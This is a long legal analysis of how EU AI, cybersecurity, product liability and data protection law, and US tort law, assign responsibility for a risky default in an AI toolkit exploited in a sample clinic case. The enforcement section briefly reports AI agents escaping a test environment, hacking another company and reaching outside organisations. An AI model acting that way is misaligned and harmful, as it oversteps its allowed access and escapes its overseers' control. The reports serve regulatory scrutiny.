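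The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article and took effect on 27 July 2026. The original provider's duty to help now expressly includes providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A breach can now lead to a fine.

When a vendor answers a security report by saying the behaviour is intended, the reply shows that the vendor knew about it. The vendor could still argue that behaviour working as designed is neither a limitation nor a failure. That reading seems weak, because the duty exists to let the new provider meet the Act's requirements, including Article 15, and to do so the new provider must know how outsiders could misuse the system.

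The duty applies only to a company that put an AI system on the market. A provider that sells access to a bare model is not covered, because it has not supplied a system. A provider that sells a finished chatbot is covered, but might avoid the duty by banning high-risk uses in its terms. Google's ban on clinical use of Gemini might exempt it in the case of a medical product, though a regulator could ask whether the ban was clear enough.

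Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this list by name and made breaches of Article 25(4) finable too. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

### The gap around free toolkits

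The written agreement requirement does not apply to suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption covers toolkits but not general-purpose models. *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that such developers should be encouraged to document their work, for example with data sheets. MCP's official toolkits are open source, so their maintainers would not need a written agreement even with the maker of a high-risk medical product.

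Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the Act's open-source exemptions are "not blank cheques". One limit may come from a recital saying that AI components a company "otherwise" monetises, including through related services or a software platform, should not benefit from the exemptions. A gives its toolkit away but sells the model that most of the toolkit's users will connect to it, which a regulator could call monetisation. A would answer that the toolkit works with any company's model, that the recital refers to AI components, and that a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A has the stronger argument if its toolkit works equally well with rivals' models.

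The gap is even wider for a protocol, because the Act has no role for whoever maintains a specification, the document that tells programmers how to write compatible software. When a company builds the same launch behaviour into its own product, as Google has with Gemini CLI, the product is an AI system and the company is its provider. But a coding tool is not normally high-risk, so the Act's rules on safe design still do not apply.

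The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a small library and cannot sign an agreement with every hospital supplier that downloads it. Log4j's maintainers did not even know who their users were. The exemption makes much less sense for a toolkit written by a model provider's paid staff, because the provider already has contracts with many of the firms that use it.

### What disclosure does

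Suppose a provider tells everyone about a risky default and leaves it unchanged. The effect depends on which duty applies:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Effect of a public caution about a toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53: information for integrators | Provider of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Helpful if the toolkit counts as a means of integration, but the provider must still document the model |
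| Article 55: reducing systemic risk and protecting the model | Provider of a model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Not enough if the default creates a systemic risk, which it usually does not |
| Article 25(2): help for a new provider | First provider of a system that another company makes high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Partial, because the duty is to inform the new provider |
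| Article 25(4): written agreement | Supplier to the provider of a high-risk system | Same dates | None, but free open-source tools are exempt |
| Articles 9 and 15: safe design and cybersecurity | Provider of a high-risk system | Same dates | Not enough if a safer design is feasible |

A provider that publishes such a caution has therefore usually not breached the Act, mainly because the Act set no requirements for its toolkit. Describing the caution as compliance with the Act would be misleading.

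If the Commission finds a breach, calling the behaviour "intended" could still count against a model provider. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that has written that it chose the behaviour on purpose can hardly claim it was an accident.

### Dates

The high-risk rules, including Articles 9, 15, 25 and 26, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that complying was more work than expected.

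The rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells a high-risk system with a risky default in 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether fixing the default would count as a significant change, so a cautious lawyer might advise against touching it. The Commission could remove that problem by issuing guidance that a security fix does not end the exemption.

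### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 60 million euros.

A fine would come late in the process. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first tool of choice. If talks are not enough, it can request information or access to the model, order the provider to reduce risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

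The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

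Two of the companies had recently reported serious incidents: an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

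Part of the difficulty is the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts about how far the Commission's powers extend, and a similar incident at Google.

These cases concern what models did. None of the reports mentions a fine, or a request about a toolkit or a default setting. The AI Office is unlikely to begin enforcement with a launch field if it has to argue about its powers over a model that broke into another company.

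A company that builds on a model can also report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its complaint. The channel covers only the rules for models, so it would not cover a complaint about a toolkit.

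National authorities supervise most integrators and deployers. The AI Office supervises a system itself when the same company provides both the system and the model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only eight countries had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

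### Whether the Act asks too much of integrators

Critics object that the heaviest duties fall on the firms least able to meet them. If B's assistant were high-risk, B would have to guarantee the security of a product whose most complicated part it cannot inspect, and negotiate a written agreement with a supplier many times its size. The maker of the free toolkit would have no duties to B. The Omnibus acknowledges that most companies in the EU are small.

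Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model gives the complaint an economic basis. In it, the provider stopped contributing when a weak safety minimum applied only to the specialist. The comparison is imperfect because the Act also binds model providers, but for toolkits the law looks much like a rule that binds only one side.

The reply is that only the integrator knows what the product is for, so a duty on A to make its model safe for every possible use would be impossible to meet or too vague to mean anything. The strict duties also apply only to a limited set of uses. Small firms can use simplified documentation, and their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large provider's is the higher of the two. At 3%, a small firm with a turnover of 3 million euros faces a fine of at most 90,000 euros.

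*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. On these principles, the reply holds for models but not for toolkits. B controls how the model is used and can foresee the danger to patients. But A controls the toolkit's default, benefits when integrators adopt the toolkit, and could foresee the attack from the day it received the researcher's report. The Omnibus improved the flow of information from the first provider of a system to the next, but it kept the exemption for free tools.

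### The result in the sample case

A has probably not breached the AI Act. It must document its model for B, and the Commission could fine it for failing to do so, but the toolkit's default is not a property of the model. If A's model poses systemic risk, A must also protect the model, but the attacker never touched it. A's reply that the behaviour was intended therefore has no legal consequence under the Act.

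B is a provider, but its system is probably not high-risk. Since August 2026, B has had to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI. It must also support its staff's understanding of AI. Meeting these duties would not have closed the page. The clinics have even fewer duties, and none relates to the attack.

The authority most likely to contact B is a data protection regulator. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies alongside the Act. It requires the clinics and B to protect patients' records with appropriate security, and the clinics must normally report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. A regulator could fine B for its open page without deciding whether A's default was a good idea.

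The outcome would change if B first sold the assistant in 2028 and advertised it for ranking emergency patients. B would then have to assess the assistant's risks and secure the whole product, which would probably have exposed the open field. A would have to make a written agreement with B about the hosted model, but the agreement would not have to cover the toolkit, which let the attacker in, as long as the toolkit stayed free and open source.

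## The EU Cyber Resilience Act's duty to ship secure default settings

The AI Act hardly applies to a toolkit that is neither a model nor a system. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers ordinary software and requires secure default settings. But it will not apply in full until December 2027, and its main duties may not apply to a free toolkit.

### What the Act covers and when

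The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, even indirectly. These include routers, code editors, and software components that a company supplies separately for others to build into their own products. The company that develops a product and markets it under its own name is the manufacturer, even if it charges nothing. Medical devices, cars and some other products have their own security rules instead.

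Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report attacks that exploit vulnerabilities in their products. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the design rules until their makers substantially modify them. The AI Act has a similar exemption, but whether fixing a risky default would end it is unclear. The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer, because updates that only reduce a security risk do not count as substantial modifications under its preamble. A new feature that increases the risk does count, so a toolkit whose makers keep adding features would probably not stay exempt for long. The reporting duties apply to both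 old and new products.

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published guidance with 67 practical examples (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). It is not binding, but national authorities are expected to consult it to interpret the rules consistently, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

### The secure default requirement

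Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. Manufacturers must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and limit the points where an attacker could get in.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a less secure configuration only for a tailor-made product. The exception could apply if a hospital commissioned a program for a closed laboratory network and asked in writing for a version without a login. It would not cover a toolkit that anyone can download, whatever its licence says, or a standard booking assistant sold to fifty clinics.

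Also, the requirements apply only "where applicable", and each manufacturer decides whether they apply in its own risk assessment. If it concludes that a requirement does not apply, it must justify this in its technical documentation, which an authority can demand. A manufacturer that refused a safeguard like OX Security's "dangerous mode" flag would need to have a written justification ready.

The Act does not define a secure configuration. European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but none had received official recognition under the Act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Until one does, a manufacturer and an authority that disagree about a default will have to argue from the Act's general wording.

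### Whether the maker's intention matters

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not mention the maker's intention, and a deliberate design can have a weakness, even though "flaw" might suggest a mistake. A vendor therefore cannot take a behaviour outside the definition by calling it intended. Documenting the behaviour does not exclude it either, whereas the CVE rules allow an exception for well-known and well-documented defaults.

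Read literally, the Act's definition of a vulnerability would include every Python interpreter. But the Act bans only supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. If only the developer can write the launch entry on a laptop, an adversary has nothing to exploit. The same toolkit behind a public web page is exploitable, but the maker can argue that the weakness is in the page.

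The maker's intention also matters indirectly, because the Act considers a product's intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in its instructions and advertising. Provider A could write that its toolkit is only for commands fixed by the developer. But a product must also be secure under conditions its maker can reasonably foresee, and after OX's reports on GPT Researcher and LangFlow, few toolkit makers could call an exposed launch field unforeseeable.

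The instructions must also describe any foreseeable misuse that could create a significant risk. A manufacturer would therefore have to include a caution like A's, but the caution would not replace the secure default.

### What integrators must check and report

Manufacturers must take care that third-party components don't make their products insecure. This includes free components whose makers have no duties under the Act. The preamble lists four checks and expects manufacturers to use one or more of them, depending on the risk. For A's toolkit, firm B would probably have had these results in the months before the attack:

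| Check | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Does the component carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules? | No, and a free toolkit may never carry it |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Yes, if A repairs ordinary bugs |
| Do public databases list a vulnerability in it? | No, because A called the behaviour intended |
| Do additional security tests find a problem? | Yes, if the tester enters the name of another program |

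A missing CE mark is normal for free software, so B could have discovered the problem only through the tests, which are also the most expensive check. A component that starts programs on a server with patients' records probably calls for them, but a small firm could easily have stopped after the first three checks.

An integrator that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and fix it in its own product. It must also share any code it writes for the fix. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the final guidance gives companies more flexible ways to do this.

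If the maintainer replies that the behaviour is intended, the integrator must still supply a secure product, because its duties cover all the product's components. It could remove the dangerous feature, allow only a fixed list of complete commands, confine the program the toolkit starts, or change its own copy of the toolkit. The Act gives it no way to appeal the reply. If the maintainer is outside the Act, every integrator has to make the same repair separately. In the earlier cost comparison, this was the more expensive arrangement once more than 20 integrators used the toolkit.

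The reply that a default is intentional is much weaker if the maintainer is itself a manufacturer, because the Act then requires it to repair vulnerabilities in its own product without delay and give integrators the information they need to comply.

### Free toolkits and open-source stewards

The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a company can meet that condition without charging for the product. The preamble lists other signs of commercial activity, such as selling technical support for more than it costs or offering a software platform through which the company "monetises other services". *Open source projects* (2025), a draft guide by the open-source working group ORC WG, gives Google's Android as an example of such a platform.

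The test is narrower for free components that other manufacturers build into their products, which the Act covers only if the original manufacturer monetises them. Neither regular releases nor financial support from companies is enough by itself. The final guidance confirms that freely available open-source software is generally outside the Act unless it is part of a commercial activity, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*.

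The Act has a lighter set of rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Many foundations are stewards, and a company that publishes free software can be one too. A steward has four main duties:

- It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, including how the project's developers handle vulnerabilities.
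- It must cooperate with national authorities when they ask.
- It must report attacks that exploit the software, to the extent that it takes part in development.
- It must report severe incidents in the systems it provides to developers.

An open-source software steward does not have to ensure secure defaults, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. This suits projects like Log4j, whose volunteers could not have handled the paperwork required of a manufacturer.

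MCP's status under these rules is less clear because a company started it and later donated it to a foundation. The specification is a document, so it is probably not a product. The official toolkits are software, and the non-profit foundation that now governs them fits the description of a steward. If it is a steward, nobody has to give the toolkits a secure default, but every manufacturer that builds them into a product must make that product secure.

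Anthropic's engineers can keep writing code for the toolkits without making the company a manufacturer, because the Act exempts people and companies that contribute to free software for which someone else is responsible. A critic could still call Anthropic the original manufacturer and argue that it monetises MCP by selling models that use it. Anthropic could answer that its competitors' models use MCP too and that it no longer owns the project. Anthropic's argument seems better as long as the foundation makes the decisions in practice, because otherwise a donation would be an easy way to avoid the duty.

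The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance does not explicitly exclude companies that give only incidental support from being stewards. A company that lends a foundation two engineers therefore cannot be certain whether it is a steward.

### Desktop and coding applications

The foundation's lighter duties do not extend to the applications that AI companies sell. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the final guidance, the Act covers software that a company supplies to the user but usually not software that it runs remotely. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all run on the user's machine. An application that is free to download can still be commercial if it brings customers to the company's paid models.

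From December 2027, Anthropic could therefore be required to make the launch behaviour safe in Claude Code but not to change it in MCP's toolkits. There is a good argument that an application's default is secure if the application shows the user the exact command and waits for approval.

Cursor would find it harder to defend leaving Workspace Trust off by default. It could repeat in its risk assessment that restricted mode breaks the AI features, but an authority could reply that Workspace Trust only asks users to choose a mode, and that those who need AI could choose the normal one. Google told OX that the launch behaviour in Gemini CLI was a known issue, so it could hardly deny knowing about it, though it could still dispute that the behaviour is exploitable.

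### Hosted services and the NIS2 Directive

The Act covers remote data processing only as part of a product. The product must need the processing to perform one of its functions, and the product's manufacturer must have developed the processing software or be responsible for its development. The Act can therefore cover a hosted model as part of one product but not another. For example, it probably covers Anthropic's model as part of Anthropic's own desktop application, but not as part of a product that another company builds on Anthropic's API.

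A website used only through a browser is not a product unless it supports a product's functions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The main EU security law for cloud services is the NIS2 Directive, which generally applies to medium-sized and larger providers. It requires these providers to manage the risks to their networks and systems and to report significant incidents, but it has no rule like Annex I's on the default settings of what they sell.

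Google's API keys fall under NIS2 rather than the Cyber Resilience Act, because they give access to hosted services. An authority could ask whether Google had managed the risk that keys published for maps would give access to private files in Gemini. It would have a weaker legal basis for demanding that every new key start with restrictions.

The Act could still apply to a company that puts a Google key in a phone app it sells. The app is a product, so the company must protect its users' data even if it followed Google's instructions exactly. Google has the same duty for its own apps and the hosted services they need.

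Some cloud services may have to comply with both laws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists this overlap among the problems the final guidance left unresolved.

### The first months of reporting

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the platform for these reports, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

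The manufacturer must also tell the affected users and explain how they can protect themselves. If it does not do so in time, the national response team can inform them. This notice resembles the email that A could have sent to its customers, but the duty starts only after an attack, when the first victims have already suffered losses.

A manufacturer that insists a behaviour is intended may decide that it has nothing to report. The Act's definition of a vulnerability gives little support for that decision, but somebody has to notice the missing report. Researchers can notify a national incident response team, which must tell the manufacturer if attackers are already exploiting the problem. Whether the public learns of the problem depends partly on the manufacturer, because ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the European database only with the manufacturer's agreement and after a fix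 or another protective measure is available.

Little evidence exists yet of how well the system works. The platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so authorities cannot tell from the form alone whether the manufacturer met the 24-hour deadline. The number of reports does not appear to be public, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

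### The result in the sample case

B's duties depend on how it delivers the booking assistant. If B runs it on its own servers and the clinics use it through a browser, the assistant is probably not a product under the Act. B is probably also too small for NIS2 to cover it as a cloud service. The GDPR would still apply. A large clinic may come under NIS2 as a healthcare provider, and would then have to consider the security of suppliers such as B.

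If the clinics install the assistant on their own machines, B is a manufacturer. If an attack happened today, B would have to send the early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and inform the clinics. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

If B first sold the installed version in 2028, supplying it with the open field would break the secure default rule, and A's reply to the researcher would not be a defence. B's maximum fine would be 15 million euros, even with a turnover of 3 million, because the Act does not set a lower maximum for small firms. The equivalent maximum under the AI Act would be 90,000 euros. Authorities must take B's size into account, so the fine would probably be far smaller.

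A's position depends on whether it monetises the toolkit, which is as arguable here as under the AI Act. If an authority decided that it does, A would have to restrict the launch field from December 2027 or justify leaving it open. Otherwise A would probably be a steward and could keep the default without risking a fine. Either way, if A built the toolkit into its own desktop application, it would have to make that application secure by default.

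## Who pays for damage under product liability and negligence law

Companies that break the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act can be fined, but the fines do not go to the people harmed. In the sample case, the patients would have to claim compensation from the clinics, firm B or provider A, in court if necessary. They would rely mainly on product liability and data protection law in the EU, and on product liability and negligence law in the United States.

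### What "we intended it" does in court

Product liability law distinguishes a badly made unit from a badly chosen design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", as a bottle with a hairline crack does. A customer injured by the bottle does not have to show that the bottler was careless or could have designed a better bottle.

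A provider blocks this easy claim by calling a behaviour intended. A's toolkit started the program named in the settings field, as A had planned, so it had no manufacturing defect. The patients would have to show that the design was unreasonable or that A's warning was inadequate, which is much harder.

The patients can also use the reply as evidence that A knew how the toolkit behaved by the date it was sent. From then on, A cannot plausibly argue that it overlooked the danger. An American jury may also award punitive damages on top of compensation if it decides that a company consciously disregarded other people's safety. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld 3.5 million dollars in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. Ford's managers had known of the weakness from crash tests and had decided against cheap improvements.

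However, the reply does not show that A intended the harm. Courts generally treat harm as intended only if the defendant wanted it or knew it was substantially certain to happen. A wanted its toolkit to start programs and knew some integrators might expose the field. Claims over a risky default will therefore usually concern design, warnings or negligence.

A provider can also defend itself by showing how it made its decision. If A's records show that its engineers compared the open field with a restricted one, estimated how many integrators each would affect, and gave reasons for their choice, a court might find the choice reasonable even if another company would have chosen differently. A one-word answer such as "expected" would not help A much, so the case would depend on its internal documents.

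### Software under the revised EU Product Liability Directive

Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

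Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software or lost data. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software supplied only by download. A new release that substantially modifies a toolkit counts as a new product under the revised Directive. It is less clear which rules apply when a developer downloads an old version for the first time in 2027.

The revised Directive settles that software is a product however the customer uses it, including over the internet. B's booking assistant therefore counts as a product even if the clinics only open it in a browser, although the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover that version. Information is not a product, and the preamble gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. A could argue that it only published source code, but this argument is weak for a toolkit that developers install and run.

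A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what one customer hoped for. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of them matter for a default:

- the product's design and its instructions
- reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances"
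- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it
- mandatory safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity

By this test, B's assistant is almost certainly defective, because nobody expects a clinic's booking page to let strangers run programs. It is less clear whether the toolkit is defective. A can argue that developers expect a program launcher to launch programs, but the patients can reply that this misuse was foreseeable because A knew from the researcher's report that integrators might expose the field.

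A could not rely on the caution in its documentation alone, because under the preamble warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". Warnings are still among the circumstances considered in judging whether a product is defective, so the caution could support A's argument that the toolkit was safe enough for its intended developers.

The Directive also protects a company that improves its product. A court may not find an old version defective solely because a better one exists, so A could restrict the launch field without admitting that the open field was a defect. The CVE rules offer less protection on this point.

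### How the provider's knowledge counts in the EU

Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault, so A cannot defend itself by showing that it thought carefully about the default. A manufacturer is exempt, however, if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A researcher described the danger to A six months before the attack, so A could not use this defence for that period.

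A also cannot easily argue that its responsibility ended when it released the toolkit, because a product remains under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The Directive does not oblige manufacturers to publish security updates, but it makes them liable if a missing update leaves the product defective and someone suffers damage. A manufacturer is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

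Patients must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The evidence could include the discussion in which A's staff decided to call the behaviour intended. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith warns companies that many EU countries do not protect in-house lawyers' advice from disclosure.

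Courts must also presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's secure default rule could trigger this presumption. To rely on it, the patients would only have to show that the rule applied to the toolkit and that A breached the rule. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

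### Component makers, attackers and free software

An integrator is liable for a defective component that it builds into its product. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two divide the cost under national law.

A component maker is exempt if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. This is A's best defence, because B chose to put the field on a public page. The patients would reply that the page was dangerous only because the toolkit started any program it was given. The Directive does not specify what happens when both designs contributed, so national courts will have to decide.

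Neither company can reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Liability stays the same when a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. Under the same rule, A cannot reduce its liability by pointing to B's mistake if the toolkit itself is defective. An injured person's carelessness can reduce the compensation, for example if they ignored an update, but the patients had nothing to install.

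Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and national law cannot cap the amount. Contracts can still affect how A and B divide the cost. A might pay the patients and then demand the money back from B under an indemnity like OpenAI's. Under the Directive, an integrator's agreement not to recover its costs from a small software maker is binding. This would protect a toolkit company with ten employees, but not a large provider.

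Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The Log4j volunteers would therefore owe nothing, while a company that built Log4j into its product would be liable for Log4j's defects. In principle, software from a non-profit organisation is also exempt, which would probably protect the foundation that now governs MCP.

Provider A's toolkit is not exempt just because it is free. The preamble treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the maker uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. The Directive would therefore cover a toolkit that reported on identifiable developers to help A's sales staff. If the toolkit collects no such data, the dispute is whether attracting customers to a paid model is a commercial activity. A court has more freedom to decide that it is because the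 Directive has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's narrower test for free components.

### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that isn't used only for work. The Directive now also covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Nicolas describes this right to claim for lost data as one of the main changes for German consumers.

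Data with any professional use is excluded, which could defeat claims by some of the 200 patients who lost photographs. A holiday picture is clearly private, but if a patient uploaded a picture of a rash for the doctor to examine, B could argue that the clinic used it professionally. A patient who still has the original on a phone has suffered no financial loss. National law determines whether the others can claim for sentimental value.

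The new rules make small claims easier by abolishing the 1985 rules' 500-euro threshold for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Few people would have spent more than 500 euros on recovering their photographs, so the old threshold would have ruled out most such claims.

A leak alone does not qualify for compensation, because copying a file does not destroy it and the preamble excludes privacy infringements and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

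The Directive would therefore give almost nothing to the victims in Google's API key case, because the charges were purely financial losses, their files were only leaked, and many of the victims were businesses. They would have to rely on their contracts with Google.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had shown no public progress.

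Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The Netherlands and Slovakia were close to finishing in September, and other countries may have finished since.

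A patient generally cannot use a directive against a private company until national law has put it into effect. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Until Austrian law implements the directive, an Austrian patient with deleted photographs would probably have a weaker product liability claim than a Hungarian one, even if both used the same assistant.

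The new laws will also differ between countries. Finland does not allow manufacturers to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also make it easier for courts to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to sue in the most favourable country. The easier presumption would matter little for A's toolkit, because an expert could explain the launch field to a judge in a few minutes.

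### Compensation for leaked records under the GDPR

The GDPR covers the leak that the Directive leaves out. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage, including distress, because an organisation breached the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. In the sample case, the clinics are controllers and B is their processor.

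In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had copied data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax authority. The court held that people can be compensated for fear that their data will be misused if they prove that the fear is well founded. A successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the data controller has to prove that it was adequate. The controller also cannot escape liability merely because the attackers were outsiders.

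A German case shows how the GDPR can apply to a risky default. Facebook's standard setting let anyone find a user by telephone number, and strangers exploited this to collect data on about 533 million people. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of personal data is itself damage, and suggested 100 euros as a reasonable amount for that loss alone. It also told the lower court that the default had probably breached the GDPR's principle of collecting and using no more data than necessary, even though Facebook had chosen the setting deliberately and users could change it.

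This reasoning applies to Facebook because Facebook controlled the data. A publishes a toolkit that B runs on its own servers, so A is neither controller nor processor for that part of the assistant. A does process the text that B sends to the hosted model, but the attacker never accessed the model. A would therefore probably owe the patients nothing under the GDPR.

A claim against A may still be possible under national negligence law. In 1986 the same German court held that Honda had to watch for dangers from accessories that other companies made for its motorcycles, and to warn riders about them. The patients could argue that A likewise had to warn integrators effectively once it knew that its toolkit became dangerous when used behind certain web pages. But no German court appears to have extended this duty to a free software toolkit.

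### How American courts judge a design

American product liability is mostly state law and varies by state. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant needs to describe a practical alternative, including its cost and what users would lose.

OX Security's "dangerous mode" flag is the best candidate for a safer alternative design to the MCP launch behaviour, and a claimant could cite llmist as evidence that the flag is practical. The maintainers would probably answer that the flag would disrupt existing products. A list of approved programs would be a weaker candidate because OX bypassed one in Flowise.

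California gives claimants two other routes. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that its design caused the injury. Under the second route, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A would have to justify the open field with evidence, and its brief reply to the researcher would be weak evidence.

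A warning does not excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer. Warnings matter more when no safer design is available, and A must then show that it warned the right people. American courts often let a supplier warn an expert intermediary instead of the final user, as when a drug company warns doctors. In a 2016 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court let a supplier leave warnings to the buyer if it reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others and had either warned the buyer or known that the buyer was, or should have been, aware of the danger.

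A sensibly warned integrators, because patients cannot change a toolkit. But a court might doubt that A reasonably relied on B to act on a warning that B may never have seen.

The component supplier rule favours A. A component supplier is liable only if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier substantially helped to integrate it and the integration made the finished product defective. Someone who sells sound screws is not liable when a customer's badly built chair collapses. A did not help to design B's web page. If A's engineers had worked with B on the assistant, as providers sometimes do for large customers, A would be much more exposed to liability.

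A also gave the toolkit away, but this may not protect it. The Restatement includes companies that supply a free product to promote another commercial activity, and a free toolkit that leads developers to a paid model fits that description quite well.

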